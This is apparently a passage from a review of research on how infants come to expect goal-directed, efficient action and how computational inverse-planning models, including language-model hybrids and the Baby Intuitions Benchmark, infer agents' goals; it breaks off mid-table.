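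There is little evidence from newborns on whether expectations about agents are innate. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, cite a finding that newborns prefer to watch physical events in which one thing seems to cause another. But they add that nobody has shown that newborns, human or animal, attribute causal powers to agents.

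### Where the expectations might come from

Spelke proposes that infants start life with "core knowledge", a few abstract systems of knowledge that each deal with one domain. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023), which summarises her 2022 book, lists six such systems, including one that deals with agents. The systems work automatically and unconsciously, guide children's learning and last throughout life.

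*Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) bases its case for core knowledge on studies of infants, adult nonhuman primates, and people in different cultures. Spelke also argues that learning needs something to start from. A baby with no idea that movements have goals would not know whether to remember a hand's speed, its shadow or the toy it ends up holding. Evolution should supply abstract concepts, because "plant" is useful to descendants wherever they live, while "coconut" is useful only to some. Core knowledge is therefore meant to be sparse. Spelke thinks, for example, that infants learn to judge helpers and hinderers morally.

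Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues propose a richer early system that lets infants reason about what agents want and know, and leads them to expect agents to act rationally on both. The proposal's main advantage is that it explains several findings together. Six-month-olds took a woman's reaches as a sign of preference only when she could see both toys, and five-month-olds attributed goals to a box. Infants have presumably never seen a box that had preferences, so they can't have learned about one directly, though they might have extended to boxes what they had learned about people.

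Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville give a larger role to infants' own actions, arguing that babies come to understand what reaching is for partly by reaching. Infants often begin to understand an action at about the age when they can perform it. In an experiment that Robson and Kuhlmeier describe, infants of six, eight and ten months could all predict the target of a whole-hand grasp, which they could make themselves. Only the eight- and ten-month-olds predicted the target of a grip between finger and thumb, which babies typically master at about eight months. But older babies have also seen more people pick up small things, which could explain the difference. A training study is harder to explain that way. Ten-month-olds who practised using a cane to get a toy later understood the goal of someone else using a cane, while those who had only watched the training did not.

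Ted Ruffman and Markus Paulus have argued that infants can predict many actions by learning regularities in behaviour, without any concept of wanting. For example, people usually look at a thing before they pick it up, and a hand that has gone left several times will probably go left again. This account has the advantage of relying on learning abilities that babies need anyway. It can also explain the replications in which infants looked ahead to a hand's old location and not to its old target.

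Infants' expectations about unfamiliar obstacles are harder to explain if they are learned from experience. Skerry and colleagues argue against a related theory, based on associations between actions and their effects, because an infant would need to learn separately what happens in each kind of situation. A baby who had learned only how people reach across an empty table would have no basis for predicting how they reach over a box. A learner that generalises well might need fewer examples than this suggests, but it would have to represent something more abstract than particular movements.

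### What sticky mittens teach

Babies usually start reaching for and grasping objects at four or five months. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, helped 30 infants of about three months pick up toys before that age. The infants wore Velcro-covered mittens and played for 200 seconds with a small bear and ball that stuck to the mittens, so even a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy. The researchers randomly assigned 15 infants to play before taking Woodward's reaching test and 15 to play afterwards. The person they watched in the test wore a similar mitten.

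Of the 15 infants who had already played, 11 looked longer when the hand switched to the other toy than when it followed the old toy to a new place. Only 4 of the 15 who had not yet played did so. Among those who played first, the effect was larger in infants who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens on (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent just looking at the toys did not reliably predict the effect (0.18), nor did contact without the mittens (0.13). Fifteen infants are too few to show that these correlations really differ. Another 17 infants cried and could not finish.

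Random assignment provides good evidence that the play changed how infants saw the reach, but it doesn't show what they learned. Sommerville and colleagues suggest that the infants may have noticed what mittens do to toys, or learned how people move their eyes and bodies when trying to get something. If so, watching someone else use the mittens should have helped too. Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 infants who wore the mittens with 30 who watched, and found that acting had an effect that watching did not.

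The training also had oddly narrow effects. According to Liu and colleagues, trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. If the training had taught them the concept of a goal, they should be able to apply it to other toys.

Skerry and colleagues' three-month-olds looked longer at a needlessly arched reach only if they had practised with Velcro mittens. Twenty infants who wore the same mittens without Velcro did no better than 20 with no training. But the trained infants had practised at a table with no barriers, so they couldn't have learned there that people reach over obstacles and otherwise reach straight.

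Skerry and colleagues conclude that the infants already assumed that people act efficiently, but could not use the assumption until the training helped them identify the goal. Similarly, an adult who has never seen a vending machine may assume that a woman pressing its buttons is doing something sensible, but can't judge whether she is pressing too many until a can drops out. The infants might have learned from the training that a hand can carry an object along with it, or that people often want objects. The infants in plain mittens handled the same toys without success, which favours the first possibility, though the training may also just have drawn attention to reaching.

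It is still unclear how much the mittens teach babies about reaching itself. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies and found consistent effects on how infants see other people's actions, but weak and conflicting effects on how they reach. They count six independent studies with effects on perception, although one of these, by Liu and colleagues, did not train any infants. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, tested 96 three-month-olds in Sweden and found that two weeks of daily practice did not make them more successful at reaching.

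If practice doesn't improve reaching, it is hard to say that infants understand reaches better because they have become better at reaching. But the two lines of research measured different things. Infants in Sommerville and colleagues' study looked at and touched the toys at the same time more when wearing the mittens, and a few minutes of success might change what infants notice without giving them a lasting skill.

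### Understanding reaches before reaching

Liu and colleagues tested whether untrained three-month-olds could understand efficient reaching. They suspected that grasping confuses young babies because whether a hand can lift a ball depends on the ball's weight and the force of the grip, neither of which is visible. A ball that lights up when touched is easier to understand. Velcro may have helped similarly, because touching a toy was enough to move it.

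Across five experiments, 152 infants with an average age of 107 days watched a person reach in an arc with a barrier present. The barrier then disappeared, and the person reached either in the same arc or directly.

| What happened to the ball | Barrier at first | Infants | Looking at arched reach | Looking at direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picked it up | In the way | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
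| A bare hand picked it up | In the way | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| It lit up when touched | In the way | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| It lit up when touched | Beyond the ball | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| It lit up after the hand stopped short | In the way | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
| It lit up when touched (repeat) | In the way | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| It lit up after the hand stopped short (repeat) | In the way | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

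Infants looked longer at a needlessly arced reach when the barrier had earlier been in the way and the ball lit up as the hand touched it. They did not look longer when the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. Liu and colleagues preregistered the replication, and the researchers who ran it did not know which events each infant saw. These precautions make the result more convincing than most in this field, although the main analyses exclude infants whose looking had an unusually large influence on the outcome.

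The bare-handed reach also produced a difference, but barely, and the result was not reliably different from the one with the glove. Liu and colleagues then compared their two pick-up experiments with Skerry and colleagues' untrained infants, who had watched a mittened hand. The more clearly infants could see the hand, the more they looked at the needless arc. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that untrained infants may have failed earlier tests partly because a mitten hid what the hand was doing.

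These infants could not yet reach for and pick things up, so noticing when a reach is efficient can't require skilled reaching. But babies of this age already bump into objects and bat them away, which could teach them that touching a thing changes it. Van den Berg and Gredebäck describe a proposal by Juvrud and Gredebäck that infants learn about efficiency by noticing how far their own wobbly hand movements stray from a straight path, and that this learning could begin in the womb.

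The infants also may not have expected the person to be efficient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that infants may have looked longer at the arc because the barrier had vanished from a familiar path, while the direct reach was entirely new. Infants would still have had to treat a barrier in the way differently from one beyond the ball, and only when the hand seemed to cause the light. That would take fairly sophisticated attention, but not an expectation that people minimise effort. The experiments also compared only a straight reach with a curved one, so they don't show whether three-month-olds can tell a small detour from a large one.

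### Uncertain about the goal, or without the concept

In the experiments already described, Woo and colleagues found that infants of the same age could learn whether a person was pursuing a toy or a place. This suggests that they fail Woodward's test because the reaches in it are ambiguous, not because they lack the idea of a goal.

The test events made it hard to succeed by memory alone. When the evidence suggested that the person's goal was a toy, the toy appeared in a third place, where he had never reached. When it suggested that his goal was a place, that place held an object he had never touched. Infants looked longer when he reached somewhere else, even though that meant reaching for something he had touched before.

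Woo and colleagues conclude that three-month-olds are "not ignorant but open-minded" about goals. Younger and older infants make the same inference but start with different prior probabilities. A three-month-old considers a toy and a place about equally likely to be the goal, while a nine-month-old already considers the toy more likely.

This is a problem for the idea that infants first learn what goals are by reaching for things. Woo and colleagues also argue that if infants begin with only sensations of light, sound and movement, it is unclear how they would recognise goals in their own actions before extending the idea to other people.

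A learner that picks up regularities might still pass the test. Within 14 reaches, it could learn that the hand ends up at a particular toy or spot, and look longer when the pattern breaks. The control in which a hand fell limply onto a toy makes this explanation less likely. But the limp hand differed from a normal reach in three ways: it landed on its back, it fell without control, and its owner was looking elsewhere. Babies may have learned from everyday life that little follows when a hand moves like that, and so ignored where it went.

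Differences in procedure also weaken the comparison with ambiguous reaches. Infants saw those reaches in the laboratory before the pandemic, while the other infants watched a different actor by video call at home. Woo and colleagues found no sign that these differences mattered, but running the ambiguous version at home as well would check this more directly.

If this interpretation is right, infants' expectations about reaching have more than one origin. Infants expect an action to have some goal by three months, whatever the source of that expectation. They probably come to expect later, from experience, that people reach to get objects and walk to get to places.

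### What looking times leave open

These experiments cannot rule out that infants learned their expectations by watching people. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has been awake for more than 850 hours by 107 days old. Skerry and colleagues and Liu and colleagues accept that infants could have learned about efficient action from other people in that time. The infants in Woo and colleagues' study worked out one person's goal from a handful of reaches, so babies of this age can learn fast, though picking between two goals may be much easier than discovering that actions have goals at all.

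Testing newborns would shorten the time available for learning but not remove it. In his reply to Spelke's book, Vincent Reid argues that fetuses may learn from light that reaches them in the womb. Spelke answers that rats and chicks kept in the dark see at least as well at birth as human newborns do. This gives good reason to doubt that basic vision depends on light before birth, but it doesn't show what a fetus might learn from moving its own hands.

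Failures don't settle whether an expectation is innate either, since infants may have the expectation but be unable to apply it when a mitten covers the hand or the reach has two possible goals. The age at which infants first succeed is therefore not evidence for or against learning.

Psychologists also disagree about the burden of proof. Moore and Lewkowicz, two of Spelke's critics, say that researchers must treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. Spelke replies that no experiment could meet this standard, since every animal feels its own heartbeat. She is right that researchers can't wait for such an experiment, but learning from watching people reach is a specific and plausible alternative, and looking times at three months don't rule it out.

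Better evidence would come from controlling what the learner sees. Researchers can raise chicks that have never seen another animal act, then test what the chicks expect another animal to do. They can also randomly assign some human babies to watch extra demonstrations of a particular action. Spelke recommends both approaches. Experiments with chicks could show that a brain can have such an expectation without the relevant experience, but not that a human brain does.

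### What a machine designer needs to know

For someone building a machine, how babies acquire an expectation matters less than whether it is accurate and how the machine could acquire it. A designer could write the expectation into the model, for instance by specifying that agents prefer shorter routes. Alternatively, a model trained across many tasks, with thousands of simulated agents that have different goals and obstacles, might learn that nearly all of them avoid needless detours and predict that a new agent will too. Or the model could learn the expectation by training to predict what comes next in a large body of data, such as ordinary video.

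How infants acquire these expectations doesn't determine how a machine could acquire them. If babies inherit an expectation, a machine may still be able to learn it from more data than a baby ever sees. If babies learn it by moving their own arms, a programmer can still build it into a machine that has no arms. If babies learn it by watching, then some learner can acquire it from a few months of experience, but a particular neural network might not.

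Liu and colleagues cite an intermediate design, a vision model that starts with a simple ability to detect "movers" and uses it to learn what hands look like and where people are looking. This resembles the sense of "innate" in which evolution prepares an ability but experience completes it. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* describes inherited signals that guide an infant's learning in this way, and argues that babies spend so long watching adults because people need to learn more than such signals can effectively guide.

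The dispute over innateness affects how to compare the amounts of data that infants and machines need. A baby who forms an expectation after 14 reaches also draws on whatever she inherited and whatever she learned in the months before, so she has not learned about agents from those 14 examples alone. A fair comparison would give the machine a similar starting point, or count both the machine's earlier training and the baby's earlier experience.

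A learned expectation, such as that people reach for objects more often than for places, can still be useful to a kitchen robot, while an inherited one can be a poor fit for new surroundings. People are born liking sweet tastes, which presumably helped their ancestors find ripe fruit but is a bad guide in a supermarket. Even if babies inherit the assumption that effort reveals value, it would be of little use to a machine for inferring what someone browsing an online shop values, because a cheap pen and an expensive camera both take one click.

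## How inverse planning turns the expectations into inferences

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal by treating its actions as the result of planning. For each possible goal, the observer works out what an agent with that goal would probably do, then favours the goals that best predict the observed behaviour. Each infant expectation has a specific place in this calculation, so a programmer can change one and see which inferences change.

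### Bayes' rule for goals

If an agent has taken actions a₁ to a_T, the probability that it has goal g is

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

Here s₁ is the situation just before the first action, s₂ the situation just before the second, and so on. P(g), the prior, is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. Each of the other terms on the right is a likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal g would take a given action in a given situation. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the goal after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the terms on the right for every goal, then divides each product by the total of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

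The likelihood needs a theory of how agents choose. Most models assume that agents are Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q_g(s, a)) / sum over a′ of exp(β × Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s to an agent with goal g. In the simplest case, it is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action and then takes the lowest-cost route. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum covers every action a′ the agent could take, which makes their probabilities add up to one. β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

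### Two steps towards A

Suppose an agent stands between two objects, A and B, each three steps away. It can step only towards A or B, and every step costs 1. The observer considers the two objects equally likely goals.

If the goal is A, stepping towards A has a total cost of 3. Stepping towards B has a total cost of 5, because the agent has to come back. With β = 1, the probability that the agent steps towards A is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.881. If the goal is B, stepping towards A is wasteful and has a probability of 0.119. So when the agent steps towards A, the posterior for A becomes 0.881. A second step towards A raises it to 0.982.

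| β | Posterior for A after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observer can infer the goal here only by assuming that the agent is efficient. The priors are equal, and an agent with either goal could take either step, so nothing else connects the steps to the goals. An observer with β = 0, which assumes no efficiency, would learn nothing about the agent's goal even after watching it walk right up to A.

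Each step towards A multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and 1.65 when it is 0.25. An observer who chooses too high a β will therefore become confident too quickly. The value of β also depends on the unit of cost, since counting each step as two units and halving β would give the same answers.

### Where each expectation goes

| Expectation | Part of the model |
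|---|---|
| Agents pursue objects | The list of possible goals, and their priors P(g) |
| Agents act efficiently | The costs in Q_g, and a β above zero |
| Agents can't pass through solid things | The routes that Q_g allows |
| Each agent has lasting preferences of its own | A prior P(g) for each agent, which the observer updates after each episode |
| Agents act on what they can see | Q_g calculated from the agent's view of the scene |
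| Effort shows how much an agent wants something | Rewards that differ between goals, set against the costs in Q_g |

Under this formula, Woodward's reaches were ambiguous because reaching left for a bear takes the same effort whether the person wants the bear or the left-hand spot. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and 14 reaches leave the priors unchanged, so any expectation about the test has to come from the priors.

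The effort needed to reach a goal can also affect its prior probability. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), nearer goals start with a higher probability. Infants aged 14 to 16 months seem to have a similar expectation, since they looked more towards the easier of two outcomes.

### Learning about one agent over several episodes

An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly should remember something about it. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that learns two things about each agent, its preferences and its efficiency. They designed it for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, where each item consists of eight familiarisation trials and a test. The model assumes that behaviour arises like this:

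1. Each agent has preferences θ, which give the probability that it will choose each object.
2. Each agent has its own efficiency β.
3. In each trial, the agent picks a goal according to θ.
4. It then picks its steps with the Boltzmann formula, using its own β.

The model is "hierarchical" because θ and β have prior distributions of their own, where a simpler model would fix them in advance.

The prior on θ favours no object. If an agent clearly chooses a blue object over a red one in all eight trials, the model gives it a 9 in 10 chance of choosing blue next time. The figure is the same as for Ann's tea because the calculation again amounts to adding one imaginary choice of each object. The model keeps a separate record for each agent, so a new agent starts with even odds.

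The model considers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose an agent on a long line is heading for a goal that the observer already knows. Ten steps straight towards the goal would favour a β of 0.8 over 0.2 by about 27 to one. Five steps forward and five back would favour 0.2 by 15 to one. The model can therefore infer a low β from an agent's wasted steps, and then no longer treat further wasted steps as unlikely.

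The model has only one β for each agent, so wasted effort in one situation lowers the efficiency it predicts in all of them. Infants may not generalise this way, since Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds still seemed to expect efficiency at a new barrier after watching wasteful jumps. To match Liu and Spelke's interpretation, the model would need another layer that lets an agent's efficiency differ between situations.

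The model excludes objects that the agent can't reach. Suppose an agent's preferences are 0.6 for a star, 0.3 for a square and 0.1 for a circle, and a wall encloses the star. The model drops the star and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so it predicts that the agent will probably go for the square instead of waiting beside the wall. If the agent can reach only one object, its choice doesn't change the estimate of its preferences. But the model assumes that agents know what they can't reach. An agent that hadn't noticed the wall might set off for the star, and the model couldn't explain its path well.

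### Three measures of surprise

To compare the model with infants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed a counterpart to looking time. They calculate three kinds of surprise during the test trial:

- **Goal:** the largest change from the goal probabilities at the start of the trial.
- **Efficiency:** the largest change in the probabilities of the different values of β.
- **Observation:** how improbable the most unexpected moment was, given everything before it and relative to the probability of the opening scene.

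They measure the first two by adding up the absolute changes in probability and halving the total. For example, if the agent has a 9 in 10 chance of choosing blue, its goal probabilities shift by 0.1 when it goes to blue and by nearly 0.9 when it goes to red.

Another formula turns each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1. The printed formula has a sign reversed. With the sign corrected, a goal shift of 0.1 gives a plausibility of 0.99 and a shift of 0.9 gives 0.01. The model multiplies the three ratings, so one very low rating makes the whole trial implausible.

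Different violations need different measures, because an agent can change its goal while still moving efficiently, or take a pointless detour when only one goal is possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected that no single measure would be enough, but they had not yet tested this by removing measures one at a time.

The plausibility ratings are less like infant reasoning than the rest of the model. The team fitted the settings for the goal and efficiency ratings to 220 synthetic episodes that included implausible endings, and adjusted the settings for the third rating by hand. Infants don't get examples labelled "implausible". The model's near-perfect scores on most of the benchmark may depend partly on this tuning, as well as on its assumptions about agents.

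### A plan for every goal

The observer generally has to solve a planning problem for every goal to find Q_g(s, a), although the values are obvious in the example with A and B. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method that solves two planning problems per goal. Inferring goals by this method is at least as hard as classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

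The hierarchical model saves computation by searching for routes only from the squares the agent visited and their neighbours. This works because every action in the benchmark has a predictable result.

Another approach, by Pereira and colleagues, avoids planning during observation by working out each goal's landmarks in advance. Landmarks are actions that any plan for the goal must include, such as boiling water to make tea. The program then calculates what share of each goal's landmarks the agent has completed. This is fast, but it doesn't account for wasted effort. Someone who walks round the garden before putting the kettle on scores the same for "make tea" as someone who goes straight to the kettle.

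### Agents that plan only part of the way

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation needed for inverse planning by assuming that the agent doesn't work out a complete plan. The simulated agent searches until it uses up a limited budget, then follows a partial plan to the most promising place it has found. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

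The observer's program starts with a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move and drops those that have become very unlikely. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. It can also bring back a dropped goal if later behaviour makes that goal plausible again.

This approach also accounts for mistakes that come from planning too short a distance ahead, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action and sometimes picks a bad one at random. A person who plans this way may make a series of sensible-looking moves towards a dead end. In one maze, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which takes it closer to the gem but leaves it stuck, because it should have collected two other keys first. The program still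 infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

The team compared this method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its behaviour. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning computed a full policy for each goal, meaning what the agent should do in every situation. The "advance sight" version in the table was also given the situations the agent would visit, so it could focus on those.

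| Task | Possible goals | Time per step: partial plans | Time per step: full policy | Correct goal ranked first: partial plans | Full policy | Full policy with advance sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.6 s | 0.2 s | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.9 s | 154 s | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 4.2 s | 64 s | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 28 s | 1,069 s | 87% | 5% | 100% |

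These accuracy figures are from three-quarters of the way through each episode. The full-policy method scored 33 per cent with three goals and 5 per cent with 20, no better than guessing, because its calculations had not finished. With advance sight, it beat the partial plans on every task at this stage. Partial planning therefore has the advantage of giving good answers in time, but it is not more accurate when computation is unlimited.

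Across ten paths, inferences from partial planning correlated with people's judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the full-policy method with advance sight, though only eight people took part. When an agent turned back to fetch another key, the full-policy method still inferred that the agent probably wanted the original gem, because random slips could easily explain turning back.

The team used the planning model that their program assumed to generate the inefficient paths for the main comparison, which gave the program an advantage. On paths from five people, it ranked the correct goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the spelling task. The NeurIPS (2020) reviewers' main concerns were that the method assumed that environments were predictable and that the agent's planning strategy was known.

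### Too many goals to list

Even if planning for each goal takes little computation, planning for all of them takes too much when there are enough goals. The time grows in proportion to the number of goals, the number of steps and the amount of planning allowed at each step. Planning for hundreds of goals would be wasteful if a quick look at the scene could suggest the likely ones.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible. The program suggests words that complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to reject suggestions that don't fit the player's actions. If the tower reads "ink" and there is a spare P, "pink" is a good suggestion. But if the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes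 unlikely, because they would have to move the T again to use the P.

One hundred people played the guessing game, and the team measured how much their guesses overlapped with each program's. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 for the combined method, 0.31 for inverse planning over every word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for suggestions alone. The overlap between two groups of people was 0.44. The differences between the methods are small, but the combined method came closest to people's guesses when it kept only two guesses at a time, a tiny fraction of the possible words.

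Planning can only reject bad suggestions, so if the player is spelling a rare word that was never suggested, the program will choose the best of the wrong words. The source of suggestions therefore needs broad knowledge of what people do, which language models have.

### A language model writes the world

A planner also needs a description of what exists in a scene and what each action does. Programmers traditionally wrote this description by hand, often in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for objects, actions and their effects. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used a language model to write it from instructions and pictures. The model also listed the agent's possible goals and what the agent could see. An inverse planner then calculated the probability of each goal.

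They tested the system, LIRAS, on puzzles in which people judge what a character wants, believes or finds costly. To see whether the planner mattered, they also had the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the world description and then answer the questions itself. The table shows how closely each version's answers correlated with people's, and includes o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, for comparison.

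| What people judged | With planner | Without planner | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems: two keys for each door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
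| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players work together | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The planner made a large difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, even though the versions with and without it had the same description of the world. A maze in which the player walks towards a blue key shows why. If each key works only once, the path suggests gem B, because a player who wanted gem A could have taken a closer blue key. If the key can open both blue doors, A and B are about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their judgements accordingly, but the language models still rated B as more likely.

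On three of the nine measures, o3 did slightly better than LIRAS. o3 is also an old model by late-2026 standards, so these results don't show that today's best models need a planner. The results also measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about what the character wants.

### A language model proposes the goal

Robots that learn from demonstrations need more detailed goals than "get gem A". In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a vision-language model is given one to three demonstrations and writes short programs describing what the demonstrator might have been trying to do, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the goal. The vision-language model uses these scores to improve its suggestions.

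The scoring uses the Boltzmann formula twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the exact movements. It also compares the demonstration with what the person could have done instead, so a detour is evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. Infants seem to make a similar comparison when they see a detour around a wall.

The planner also helps choose between broad and narrow goals. "Put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster, keeping it upright" both fit a person who keeps the mug upright. But few of the possible ways to move the mug keep it upright, so doing so is unlikely to be chance, and the narrower goal gets more support.

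In a simulated sorting task, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, but only 22 per cent when the language model judged its own suggestions without the planner. With a real robot arm, the full system inferred the right goal in three of four tasks, while the versions without planner scoring never did. In new scenes, the planned behaviour's success rate fell from 57 per cent to 10 when the planner's scores were removed. Also leaving the detailed scene description out of the prompt recovered some of the loss, apparently because the language model had been relying too heavily on that description. Four tasks are a small test, but the planner's scores improved performance in both experiments.

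### Replacing the planner

A language model can also estimate the likelihoods. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to suggest hypotheses and to estimate how likely each action would be under each one. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a robot that helps a person build something. A language model predicts what the person would do for each design they might have in mind, then compares the prediction with what they did, so the robot does not have to find the best plan for every design.

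Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tested such likelihoods on 600 questions about videos of simulated people looking for things in a flat. Their system answered 81.3 per cent correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for humans. Without special training, increasing the language model's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only modestly, from 65.2 to 69.4 per cent. After training on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with people's goals, beliefs and actions, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as the largest model. Such a system may still rely on the efficiency assumption, but the language model has to learn it from examples.

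Another option is to use the planner only during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to look at behaviour and write down several possible goals with a probability for each. They don't tell it the true goal. Its reward is

R = sum over goals of q × [log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − log q]

where q is the probability the model gives to a goal. A goal earns more if it would have made the observed actions likely. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probabilities, so it doesn't settle on one goal too soon.

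In the example of the two steps towards A, with β = 1, a model that divides its probability equally between A and B gets a reward of −2.254, and one that is certain of A gets −0.947. The highest possible reward, −0.929, goes to a model that gives A a probability of 0.982, which is the correct posterior. Training therefore pushes the model towards the answer that inverse planning would give.

After training, the model answers in one pass without calling a planner. Zhang and colleagues found that, in grid worlds and simulated homes, it was faster and more accurate than systems that do inverse planning each time. A planner supplied the likelihoods in the grid worlds, and a language model supplied them in the homes. The trained model will learn any mistakes in those likelihoods. If the planner's likelihoods overstate how efficiently people act, the reward will favour overconfident answers.

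A language model might not need a planner, even in training. Gusmão and colleagues gave several language models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. They compared the models' answers with those of the landmark method on problems that averaged about 14 possible goals.

| Share of the actions shown | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
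|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 36% | 45% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 45% | 79% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the system ranked joint first. This explains much of GPT-OSS's early lead, since it named 4.9 goals on average when given a tenth of the actions, while the landmark method named 1.3. How much each system improved with more evidence is more important. GPT-4o hardly improved, which suggests that it was guessing from what people usually do in such settings, while GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 improved a lot. The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't help a model reach its answer. The test is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do when they can reason before answering.

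### How much people still write by hand

Hybrids remove varying amounts of the hand-coding. *Who Knows What* (2026) contrasts BIP-ALM, whose designers specified the relevant variables by hand, with AutoToM, which finds them automatically. But AutoToM works from text, and when Ying and colleagues had language models describe their puzzles, the descriptions contained too many mistakes and omissions for AutoToM to reason reliably.

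LIRAS writes its own description of the world, but its instructions give it the possible actions and the grid size. It identifies objects one square at a time, and tries again when its code fails to run. These methods would not work for an ordinary video of a kitchen. Rational Inverse Reasoning uses camera images of real objects, but its designers limited the planner to picking up, moving and placing things.

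In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) go further beyond grids by modelling a person's body and the physics of nearby objects. Their model assumes that people favour plans that take less kinetic energy. It can infer that someone might pull out one block so that the blocks above fall into place. Its judgements about goals and actions correlated with people's at 0.88, significantly better than those of a version without gravity and collisions. But Shah and colleagues also chose the basic actions in advance, such as picking up a block, stepping and jumping.

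Programmers therefore no longer have to describe every scene, but they often still decide which actions and outcomes a planner can represent. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, goals are arrangements of objects, such as one thing being in or on another. If a person wiped a table with a cloth, the system could represent "the cloth is on the table" but not "the table is clean", so it might put a cloth on a dirty table without wiping it.

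## Infants and models on the same tests

Programmers build infants' expectations into an inverse planner. To find out whether neural networks could learn the same expectations from examples, Stojnić and colleagues showed the same kinds of short animation to 11-month-olds and three networks. The animations came from a benchmark that Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) presented in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. Other researchers have since tested different models on it.

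### How the benchmark works

Each BIB episode shows simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. The observer first watches eight familiarisation trials in which an agent behaves consistently, for instance by always going to a heart rather than a square. A test trial then ends with either an expected outcome or one that should be surprising. As in Woodward's experiment, the surprising outcome usually looks more like the familiarisation trials.

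| Task | Familiarisation trials | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | An agent goes to one of two objects, always in roughly the same place | The objects swap places and the agent goes to its old object | It goes to the other object, in the old place |
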